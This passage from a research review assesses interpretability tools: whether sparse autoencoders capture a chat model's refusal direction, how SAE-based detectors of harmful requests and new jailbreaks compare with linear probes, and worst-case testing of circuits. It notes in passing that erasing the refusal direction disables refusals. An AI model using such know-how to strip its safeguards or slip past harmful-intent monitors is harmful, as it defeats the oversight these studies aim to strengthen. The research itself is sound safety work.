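r = (mean of x over harmful requests) − (mean of x over harmless requests),

where x is the activation vector at the last token position before the model's reply. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, recount what earlier researchers had found about this direction. Erasing it from a chat model's activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. An SAE that is supposed to help explain refusals should therefore be able to represent r, preferably with only a few features.

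The four researchers computed r from 64 pairs of requests. They then passed the same activations through each SAE and took the difference between the two averages again. The decoder's offsets cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

r̂ = Δ_1 d_1 + Δ_2 d_2 + Δ_3 d_3 + …,

where d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, and Δ_i is how much more active that feature is, on average, on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The chat SAE's version of r̂ pointed considerably closer to r than the web-text SAE's did.

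To find out how many features this took, the researchers ranked the features by the size of Δ_i and kept the top k. They reweighted those k directions so that their sum was as close to r as possible. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to get closer to r than a single feature of the chat SAE did.

The researchers also looked at the text on which the highest-ranked features were most active. In the chat SAE, the top two were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web-text SAE, one of the top two was often active at the end of the chatbot's answers, and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text feature closest to r was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared. An analyst with only this SAE might conclude that the model reacts to dangerous words, and miss that it also represents whether the user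 is asking for something harmful.

Rough arithmetic shows why this barely affected the average scores. Suppose one chat in 50 contains a harmful request and chats average 400 tokens. Then one token in 20,000 comes just before the reply to a harmful request. If an SAE captured nothing at those positions, and activations there varied about as much as elsewhere, its explained variance would fall by only 0.005 percentage points. The test passages held about 41,000 tokens of chat, so they would have contained about two such positions.

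The 32-to-1 comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the researchers picked features by Δ_i, and a better choice of web-text features might have matched r with fewer. The web-text SAE's full reconstruction also still contained part of r, so needing many features doesn't mean the information was lost. But people use SAEs because they hope to understand a behaviour by reading a handful of features, and the web-text SAE did not allow that here.

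### Rare concepts and small dictionaries

The researchers suggest that the web-text SAE lacked a feature for harmful requests because such requests are rare in the Pile, and training a small dictionary favours common concepts. General text about harm is more common there, which would explain the feature for "bomb".

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a much larger model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. To search for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending with the concept's name and took the five most active features. Claude then explained each feature, and a person judged whether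 any explanation specifically picked out the concept.

They repeated this search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. For each SAE, the researchers worked out the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature. In all three cases it was slightly below

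1 / (number of live features),

where a live feature is one that was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead by this definition, which left 12 million. Its threshold was therefore a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

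Templeton and colleagues speculate that this is connected to Zipf's law. Under that law, the nth most common item in a collection has a frequency of roughly c/n, for some constant c. If a dictionary with N live features covered the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency of c/N. This matches the threshold they found if c is a little below 1.

If the rule also held for the small Qwen model, an SAE with 32,768 features would have a threshold of about 1 in 33,000 tokens. Harmful requests at the rate assumed above, 1 in 20,000, would be common enough in chat logs to get a feature. They would probably be far too rare in the Pile, where few passages are requests to a chatbot. This estimate is rough because the rule comes from counts of single-word names in a far larger model.

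Templeton and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, their SAEs' training text closely resembled the text used to train Claude itself, so a feature could be missing because the concept was rare in Claude's training rather than in the SAE's. The Qwen result is less open to this doubt, because the two SAEs described the same model and differed only in their training text. Second, an SAE can represent a concept without giving it a feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The web-text SAE may have preserved part of the refusal direction in this way.

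Experiments with artificial data can test the explanation directly, because the researchers choose the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used activations built from 3,200 known features, some active on about 1 input in 16 and others on 1 in 300,000. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In all four, almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

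The TopK design recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the drop to 43% is clear evidence that rarity matters. But the other three designs recovered almost none even when features were equally common, while explaining about two-thirds of the variance. Rarity is therefore only one reason an SAE with a good average score can lack the right features.

More training data doesn't necessarily make the score a better guide. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found, across three language models, that the features SAEs learn keep getting more reproducible with more data, while measures of how well the SAEs function follow a different pattern. A dictionary may therefore still be changing after its score has levelled off.

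### Training text and model

Developers usually train a base model on general text, then finetune it into a chat model. The web-text SAE might have missed the refusal direction because of its training text, but training an SAE on the wrong version of the model could also be a problem. To separate the two effects, the four researchers trained another pair of SAEs on the Qwen base model's activations, one using chat logs and one using the Pile, and tested all four SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction.

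The SAE trained on the base model with chat logs reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text. It also had a single feature closer to the direction than any feature in the other SAE. The training text mattered more than the version of the model, even though a base model refuses reliably only after finetuning.

Galichin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the average scores of six larger models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained SAEs on each base model with 2 billion tokens of general text, then tested them on chats. Switching from general text to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. SAEs trained on the chat models with chat logs did about 9% better than the transferred ones. They had only a quarter as much training data, so they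 might have done better with an equal amount. The transferred SAEs lost very little on the Qwen models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training text.

They suggest this success is due to feature drift, meaning that finetuning mostly changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones. To test this, they looked at the tokens on which the base and chat models had clearly different activations, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the base-model SAEs still reconstructed the chat model's activations more accurately than copying the base model's activations would have. The sets of active features overlapped by only 10–50%, so the SAEs were representing the new activations with different features from the same dictionary. This is a good reason to expect fidelity to carry over to new situations, as long as they reuse old concepts.

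The same study shows that an SAE can have good average fidelity without giving a short explanation of refusal. Galichin and colleagues applied a base-model SAE to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and took the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests. The best combination of these features' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction and left 74% of its squared length unexplained. When they chose the 64 features by the base model's responses instead, the similarity was 0.34, and the two sets shared only 5 features.

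The figure of 0.51 probably underestimates what the dictionary contains, because the method allowed only positive weights and so could not subtract a feature that is active on harmless requests. In the Qwen experiment, the top three features of each SAE included one such feature. Even so, 64 features is already a lot to read for one behaviour.

### Unfamiliar questions

An SAE may also contain a suitable feature that researchers miss because they searched for it with familiar examples. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied this with answerability, which is whether a model has enough information to answer a question. For instance, a model can work out n / v if it is given n = 53 and v = 90, but it can't work out n × t if it is given only n = 17 and u = 38.

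They used public SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a chat version of Google's Gemma 2. They searched for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions, using 2,000 questions about short passages. They compared these features with linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of all the model's activations. The best features were right about 80% of the time on more questions of the same kind, and the probes about 90%.

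The features' results on other kinds of question varied widely. Several did well on the equations, and a few matched the probe on another set of questions about passages, but the features did poorly on yes/no questions. Some did fairly well on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, where the probe did badly. The conference abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* describes performance as ranging from almost random to better than the probes.

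Heindrich and colleagues then searched directly for features that worked on the other datasets, and found good ones for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities. These differed from the features they had first found using the passage questions. Combining several of those earlier features improved accuracy on passage questions but not on the other datasets. A larger dictionary would not necessarily have helped, because the existing one already had useful features. The difficulty isn't specific to SAEs, since the probes' results were also uneven.

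### New jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to a real safety use. They trained detectors to spot harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set had about 4,000 prompts and included four known jailbreaks. The harder test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources and included two jailbreaks absent from the training set. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

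On the harder set, a linear probe on the full activations gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. Detectors based on a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. A detector using about 20 features could match the probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts.

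Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this experiment doesn't show SAEs are incomplete. He argued that even if an SAE broke the activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, a detector using a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a method should work on tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the test labels, in which case an SAE could describe the model correctly and still do badly on the test.

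These objections have some force against the tests with a few features. They apply less to another test by Smith and colleagues, which used the SAE's whole reconstruction. They trained one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's rebuilt version, then measured how much worse the second one did:

| | Familiar prompts | New prompts and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
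| SAE finetuned on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on the new prompts as on familiar ones, where the reconstruction seemed to preserve nearly everything the probe needed. Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards information relevant to harmful intent. That is plausible, although the probe trained on rebuilt activations may also have learned a pattern that works only for familiar prompts.

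*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which summarises a separate set of tests, also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. After their own results and similar ones, Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They still found SAEs useful for exploring data. For example, SAE features had revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, a difference that a detector could have exploited.

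### Training on the domain of concern

If an SAE misses concepts that are rare in its training text, we can try training it on text where they are common. This worked for the refusal direction. Even an SAE trained on just the users' side of the chats, with 100 million tokens instead of 400 million, reconstructed the direction better than the web-text SAE.

Training on domain-specific text has also helped in medicine. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size. The researchers argue that the narrower domain freed features for medical concepts.

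With the number of features fixed, training an SAE on one kind of text makes it capture more of that text and miss more of other kinds. On Qwen, the chat SAE explained 5.7 percentage points more variance than the web-text SAE on chats, but 6.7 points less on web text.

Many researchers therefore mix their sources, but adding a small amount of text from a domain may not be enough for an SAE to learn that domain's concepts. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used 500 million tokens, 64% from the Pile, 35% from chat logs and 1% from research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly. A concept appearing once in 1,000 tokens of that last source would appear about once in 100,000 tokens of the mixture. For one of its two models, the study used an SAE with 32,768 features. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, an SAE of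 that size would probably not have a feature for the concept.

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) continued training an existing SAE on a mixture in which half the tokens came from 51 public safety datasets. Explained variance rose from 0.730 to 0.843 on safety text and stayed about the same on general text, and the SAE gained features for money laundering, stalking and self-harm. The improvement is large, but the safety text used for the score came from the same 51 datasets, so the result is good evidence about harms that someone has already catalogued and weaker evidence about others.

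Smith and colleagues finetuned their SAEs on chats, the right domain, but this closed only about half the gap between the feature-based detectors and the linear probe. Adding the refusal prompts used to train the detectors made no significant difference. The loss of information on new jailbreaks fell only from 0.048 to 0.039.

The larger problem is that someone has to choose the domain. The four researchers knew that refusals happen in chats, and they had a refusal direction to check their SAEs against. Anthropic's researchers included finetuning data when they trained the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the transcoder still seems to have lacked features for a request with scrambled letters.

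*Qwen-Scope* (2026) argues that safety datasets built from categories people think of miss unusual kinds of unsafe behaviour, whereas an SAE trained on text like the model's own training data will have learned many relevant concepts without anyone naming them. Developers can run their safety data through the SAE, see which safety-related features never become active, and write new examples to fill those gaps. This would not reveal a concept that the SAE itself had missed. Templeton and colleagues could tell that their SAE lacked features for many of the London boroughs because they had a complete list of boroughs, but no one has a complete list of the ways a model can misbehave.

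## Circuits compared with the full model on their worst inputs

Testers can look for bad failures without a complete list by sampling many inputs, measuring the error on each and studying the largest errors instead of the average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits. Researchers can treat a circuit as a replacement model by overriding everything outside it and comparing the result with the full network's output.

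### Three tasks and one kind of ablation

The circuits came from earlier studies of narrow tasks:

- In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has to complete "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- In the docstring task, a four-layer network has to continue the documentation of a Python function. Given `def port(self, order, match, fields, model, old, parent)` and descriptions of `fields` and `model`, it should name `old` next.
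- In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94.

To override the rest of the network, the researchers used resample ablation. They paired each clean input x with a corrupted input x̃, which follows a similar template but has different details. For the indirect-object task, a corrupted sentence names three different people, as in "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", so it doesn't single out a recipient. Wherever the circuit leaves out the connection from a part X to a later part Y, Y receives X's output on the corrupted input instead:

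input to Y = usual input − X(x) + X(x̃)

If the circuit contains everything that matters for the task, the choice of corrupted input should make little difference.

### A million pairs

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs and ran the circuit on all one million clean-corrupted pairs. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the full model's output on the clean input and the circuit's output.

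The original circuit studies had paired inputs more narrowly. An indirect-object sentence and its corrupted version shared the same place and object, and a greater-than sentence kept its event and century. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the evaluation on another million pairs matched in this way. The table gives both sets of results in nats:

| | Indirect object | Docstring | Greater-than |
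|---|---|---|---|
| Any pairing: mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Any pairing: 99.9th percentile | 10.81 | 9.46 | 4.63 |
| Any pairing: maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Matched pairing: mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Matched pairing: 99.9th percentile | 3.85 | 6.06 | 0.46 |
| Matched pairing: maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

When any pairing is allowed, the indirect-object circuit matches the full model so poorly on average that it can be rejected without checking the worst inputs.

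The matched results are a better example of bad cases that an average doesn't show, because their worst case is 15 times the average, compared with less than three times when any pairing is allowed. When the full model is certain of a name, the mean of 0.59 nats corresponds to the circuit giving that name a probability of about 55%, and the maximum of 8.83 nats corresponds to about 0.015%.

### Which pairing is fairer

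The researchers defend the broader pairing by arguing that the published explanation of the indirect-object circuit involves only names. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one. If that explanation is complete, replacing "house" with "garden" elsewhere in the network shouldn't matter.

But the original studies found and tested these circuits with matched pairs, and mixing two unrelated sentences may itself increase the divergence. In the worst pair, the clean sentence is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model predicts "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three predictions are "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the corrupted sentence. The mean divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59 with matched pairs, which suggests that most of it came from the mismatch.

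Some of the broader results are also hard to reconcile with the outputs printed beside them. In two of the ten worst indirect-object pairs, the circuit ranks the right name first, as the full model does. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so its top token must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257, or about 20 in a million. A divergence above 13 nats would require the name to have a probability of about 2 in a million, which is below that minimum. The matched indirect-object examples show no such conflict, so the matched figures are safer to rely on.

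They still include serious failures. One sentence describes Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model answers "Stephen", but the circuit confidently answers "Jacob", even though it is supposed to explain how the model avoids this mistake.

### Romantic objects and other patterns

The indirect-object circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in normal contexts but become active when a romantic object appears. The circuit would miss their contribution, and an average over all objects would partly hide the resulting error.

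Six of the ten worst pairs in the main experiment involve a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involve a basketball. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because four of those six pairs use the same clean sentence. The ten worst matched pairs are stronger evidence. They contain ten different clean sentences, and eight involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. The dataset has only eight objects, so chance alone would give about four such pairs. When the researchers grouped the full sample by object, kisses and necklaces again had some of the highest errors. They had not yet found the components responsible.

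In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called `file`. The circuit often predicted `file` even though the clean function had no such parameter. These errors seem to come from what the omitted components contributed from the corrupted input, and the clean inputs themselves may not be unusual. The researchers could not confirm a general explanation for the task's worst cases.

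The greater-than circuit did much better, giving the same top answer as the full model even on its ten worst pairs from the main experiment. The largest divergences occurred when the clean sentence had a late year, such as 1694, and the corrupted one had a year ending in 01. Only five two-digit endings are possible after 1694, compared with 98 after 1601. If both distributions were uniform over their possible endings, the divergence between them would be ln(98/5), or about 3 nats. That accounts for a little over half of the maximum divergence of 5.31.

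### What a percentile bound covers

A sample's 95th percentile may be lower than the true one. To get a value that is probably high enough, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso go slightly further up the sorted sample. For a percentile p, a margin ε and n independent draws, they take the draw at position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, counting from the smallest. This value is too low only if at least k draws fall below the true percentile, so

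P(bound holds) = P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1).

Bounding the 95th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01 takes 1,282 draws, and the tester uses the 1,231st smallest value as the bound. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 draws. The calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

It does require independent draws. The million pairs in the main experiment are not independent, because each clean input appears in 1,000 of them. The researchers suggest treating the million pairs as 1,000 draws, which gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile at the same margin.

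A bound on the 99.9th percentile doesn't limit the divergence of the remaining 1 pair in 1,000. In the matched indirect-object sample, the 99.9th percentile was 3.85 nats, but the largest divergence was 8.83. The true maximum could be higher still. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, a million independent draws with a maximum of 8.83 give 95% confidence that at most about 3 pairs in a million exceed that value, but they don't limit how far those pairs exceed it.

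The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. The indirect-object sentences came from fixed lists of names, places and objects, so a sentence about giving someone a book could not appear. The researchers expect worse results on such untested sentences, and ask what would happen if Mary secretly planned to give someone an atomic bomb.

### Inputs the full model gets wrong

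Testers can also group inputs by how the full model handles them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) separated the indirect-object prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly from those on which it prefers the giver's name. They tested the published circuit and three found by automated methods, replacing activations outside each circuit with averages. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

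The model made only 225 such errors on a separate test set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that missed all of them would lose less than one percentage point of overall agreement. But someone using that circuit to find out why the model makes mistakes would learn very little.

The rarity of errors explains only part of the gap. When the researchers gave errors half the total weight in one automated search for a circuit, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2 2B was wrong 38% of the time during circuit discovery, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections preserved 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

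Another reason is that many errors are close calls, which a small change in the circuit's output can reverse. Comparing errors with equally close correct answers narrowed several of the gaps on science questions, but the indirect-object gaps remained.

Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the attention heads that the published indirect-object circuit leaves out, each at particular positions in the sentence. With 63 of these additions, agreement on errors in the 26,000-prompt test set rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions and a control that only biased the output both did less well. This supports the broader idea that omitted components can matter on a small class of inputs, but it doesn't test the explanation about romantic objects.

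### Moving a circuit to a variant of its task

A circuit can also fail when the task stays the same but its wording changes. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including an indirect-object variant that replaces names such as Mary and John with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on other variants. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections.

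Their score measures how much of the full model's preference for the right answer the circuit recovers. It is 1 if the circuit's preference is as strong as the model's, and 0 if it is only as strong as with everything ablated. It can go above 1 or below 0. A transfer counts as a failure if the borrowed circuit scores clearly below the circuit found on the target variant.

The researchers defined "clearly" by estimating a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random resamples of the variant's 200 test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 points on a 100-point scale, with a median of 5.6. A transfer counted as a failure only if the shortfall was larger than both variants' floors.

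| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding means remembering which item goes with which container. For example, a model might be told that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, then asked what box D contains. In prompts with eight boxes, the circuit that Qwen2.5 7B used for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on eighth-box questions scored 0.93 on them. The eighth-box circuit also worked on first-box questions, so testing transfer only in that direction could wrongly suggest that either circuit works for both positions.

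In the indirect-object task, circuits found on names did not transfer to letters, or the reverse, in any of the three models. In GPT-2, the name circuit scored 56 points on letters and the letter circuit scored 83, with a noise floor of 4. The sequence-completion circuits, however, always transferred. Fidelity on familiar inputs can therefore carry over well to new ones when the model uses the same mechanism for both.

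Some circuits failed by much smaller margins. On Qwen2.5, the eighth-box circuit fell 5.9 points short on fourth-box questions, just above the floor of 5.3. The floor accounts for chance in the choice of test prompts but not in the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits found from two halves of the same variant's data shared only 58% of their combined connections, so a second search might reverse some of the closest results.

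Rai and colleagues also found that broader data can give a circuit wider coverage, but this doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, an arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and an entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. Most of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

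A model may use several mechanisms even for addition. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranked Gemma 2 2B's connections by importance for 64 combinations of operand length, such as a six-digit number plus a seven-digit one. The rankings fell into roughly five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, and swapping the lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

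### Searching instead of sampling

Random sampling is a weak way to find the worst-case error, because an optimised search can find failures that random draws would almost never reach. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso left using adversarial scores during circuit discovery to future work.

Bushnaq and colleagues use such a search as the adversary in their parameter decomposition, in both training and testing. It can wholly or partly remove supposedly unneeded pieces of the network. An earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), chose what to remove at random. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without adversarial training, a search could make the output worse than random guessing.

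The new version does better, but a longer search still breaks it:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A uniform distribution over the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so after 160 steps the altered model is confidently wrong. With random removals, its average loss was 2.84 nats, compared with 2.71 for the original, so testing only random removals would have missed the problem.

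Requiring robustness to many different removals helps prevent a replacement from merely memorizing the training data. Suppose someone built a separate component for each training text, designed only to reproduce the right output on that text. Used one component at a time, this lookup table would match the original perfectly on the training data but be useless on anything new. Requiring the other components to be harmless even when partly or fully present rules out this solution.

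But complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. A network can contain many inactive mechanisms whose small effects normally cancel out, and an adversary can keep all the effects that push the output one way and remove the rest. To limit this, Bushnaq's team applies the same removals to every passage in a batch of 128, so the search has to find a systematic weakness. They suggest judging robustness by the removals a researcher might realistically make. An attacker who can only type text cannot make these removals, so the 40-nat result doesn't show that any prompt would cause such a failure.

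A proof can cover every input in a region, including those a search would miss. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) provide such proofs for small image classifiers. They connect the full network and the circuit to the same input, then use a neural-network verifier to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance throughout a small region around each image.

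Across four image datasets, circuits chosen by testing sampled inputs met this standard in only 9.5–46.5% of cases. The circuits chosen with the verifier always met it and were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 on CIFAR-10. However, finding a circuit on that dataset took about 50 minutes with the verifier, instead of a quarter of a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

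## Dictionaries measured on typos, financial filings and jailbreaks

Proofs like those of Hadad and colleagues are infeasible for large language models, but researchers can give a model text unlike its dictionary's training data and measure what changes. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, did this with newer web pages, financial filings and prompts that tend to make models hallucinate. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used misspelt text and jailbreaks. Both groups found measurable changes, but it is harder to tell whether those changes mean the dictionary has failed, and whether an analyst would notice if it had.

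### A rotation in the activations

A model's activations on any body of text are large along some directions and small along others. Lim and colleagues argue that the directions with large activations change when the text changes, but a dictionary trained on the old text still points mainly along the old ones.

To measure this, let h be the vector that the dictionary has to reproduce, which is a layer's activations for an SAE and an MLP's output for a transcoder. Averaging the matrix h hᵀ over the new text gives a matrix M. Its r leading eigenvectors are the directions along which h is largest on average. The dictionary has r leading directions too, the ones that carry most of its decoder's weight. Write Π_new and Π_dict for the projections onto these two sets of directions. The "faithfulness gap" is

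Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is zero if the two sets span the same space and √(2r) if they are perpendicular.

The projection loss L(Π) is the average of ‖h − Πh‖² on the new text, the part of the activations that the projection drops. No set of r directions has a lower loss than the new text's own, so using the dictionary's directions can only add to it. Lim and colleagues prove that the excess satisfies

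½(λ_r − λ_{r+1}) Δ² ≤ L(Π_dict) − L(Π_new) ≤ ½(λ_1 − λ_d) Δ²,

where λ_1 ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the eigenvalues of M.

Suppose, for example, that there are two dimensions and r = 1. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and the new text's leading direction lies 30 degrees from the dictionary's, then Δ² is 2 sin² 30°, or 0.5, and both bounds equal ½ × 8 × 0.5 = 2. The best single direction loses 1 unit of squared activation on average, and the dictionary's direction loses 3.

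The gap between the old text's leading directions and the new text's is also bounded. It is at most 2‖M_new − M_old‖ divided by λ_r − λ_{r+1}, where the eigenvalues are now those of the old text. A small change in M therefore causes only a small rotation, unless λ_r and λ_{r+1} are nearly equal.

These bounds describe a simplified dictionary with only r directions. Lim and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features in a space of 768 dimensions, so it can almost certainly represent every direction if enough features are active. They call the projection loss a "surrogate" for fidelity, and their bound on the change in the model's loss needs an extra term for the difference between the projection and the dictionary's actual output.

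Their own measurements show that a large gap can come with a small change in loss. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31, and two random sets of 64 directions in 768 dimensions would have a gap of about 10.8. On financial filings, an SAE for GPT-2 small had a gap of 10.98, no better than random, but splicing it into the model changed the loss by only 0.0089.

### Shifted text compared with ordinary text

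Lim and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs for one layer each of GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. Using the GPT-2 transcoder raised the loss by 0.028 nats on web text from after the model's training cutoff, 0.020 on financial filings and 0.047 on the hallucination prompts. A rise of 0.047 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about 5%.

A transcoder also changes the loss on ordinary text, so these figures need a baseline. The paper shows the baseline for the GPT-2 transcoder only in a chart, but it gives a number for the Pythia SAE, where the change was 0.0246 on held-out text of the kind used in training. On the three kinds of shifted text, the change was 0.0216, 0.0170 and 0.0252. Only the last figure, for the hallucination prompts, is worse than the baseline, by 0.0006.

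The paper also reports comprehensiveness for ordinary text, which is the drop in the target token's score when the 32 most important features are removed, divided by the drop when every feature is removed. A high value means a few features account for the prediction. The value can exceed 1 if the remaining features lower the target token's score. The table compares comprehensiveness with the faithfulness gap for the two unadapted transcoders.

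| | Ordinary text | Newer web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small: gap | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| GPT-2 small: comprehensiveness | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| Pythia-1.4B: gap | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| Pythia-1.4B: comprehensiveness | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |

The gap grows under every shift, as the theory predicts, but comprehensiveness falls in only one case out of six. Lim and colleagues conclude that explanations generally do not remain faithful on unfamiliar text. Their data support that conclusion much less than they support the rotation, partly because the texts differ in other ways. For instance, filings are full of stock phrases, which may make the next token easier to predict.

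Comprehensiveness is also a limited measure of fidelity, because both scores in the calculation come from the model with the transcoder in place. A transcoder could score well even if its features did something quite different from the original MLP.

The hallucination prompts, which Lim and colleagues label "adversarial", come from HaluEval, a public hallucination benchmark. Nobody chose them to make this dictionary fail, so the results give little evidence of how it would do against someone trying to break it.

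### Realigning the dictionary

If the problem is a rotation, rotating the dictionary should help. Lim and colleagues' method, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, takes about 2,000 activation vectors from the new text and estimates their leading directions. It rotates the decoder to match those directions, then refits it to reduce the reconstruction error, with penalties for moving too far. It doesn't change the encoder, so the same features fire with the same strengths, but each one now adds a different vector to the output. The procedure takes half a second for GPT-2 small.

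On the hallucination prompts, adaptation reduced the GPT-2 transcoder's change in loss from 0.0473 to 0.0014 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.74 to 0.96. The researchers then tried each step separately:

| GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts | Gap (r = 32) | Comprehensiveness | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 | |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
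| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

Rotation alone closed the gap but made comprehensiveness much worse. Refitting alone left most of the gap open but still achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement in loss. The researchers reasonably conclude that the steps complement each other, since the combination did best. But if misalignment were the main cause of the poor scores, removing it by rotation should not have made comprehensiveness so much worse.

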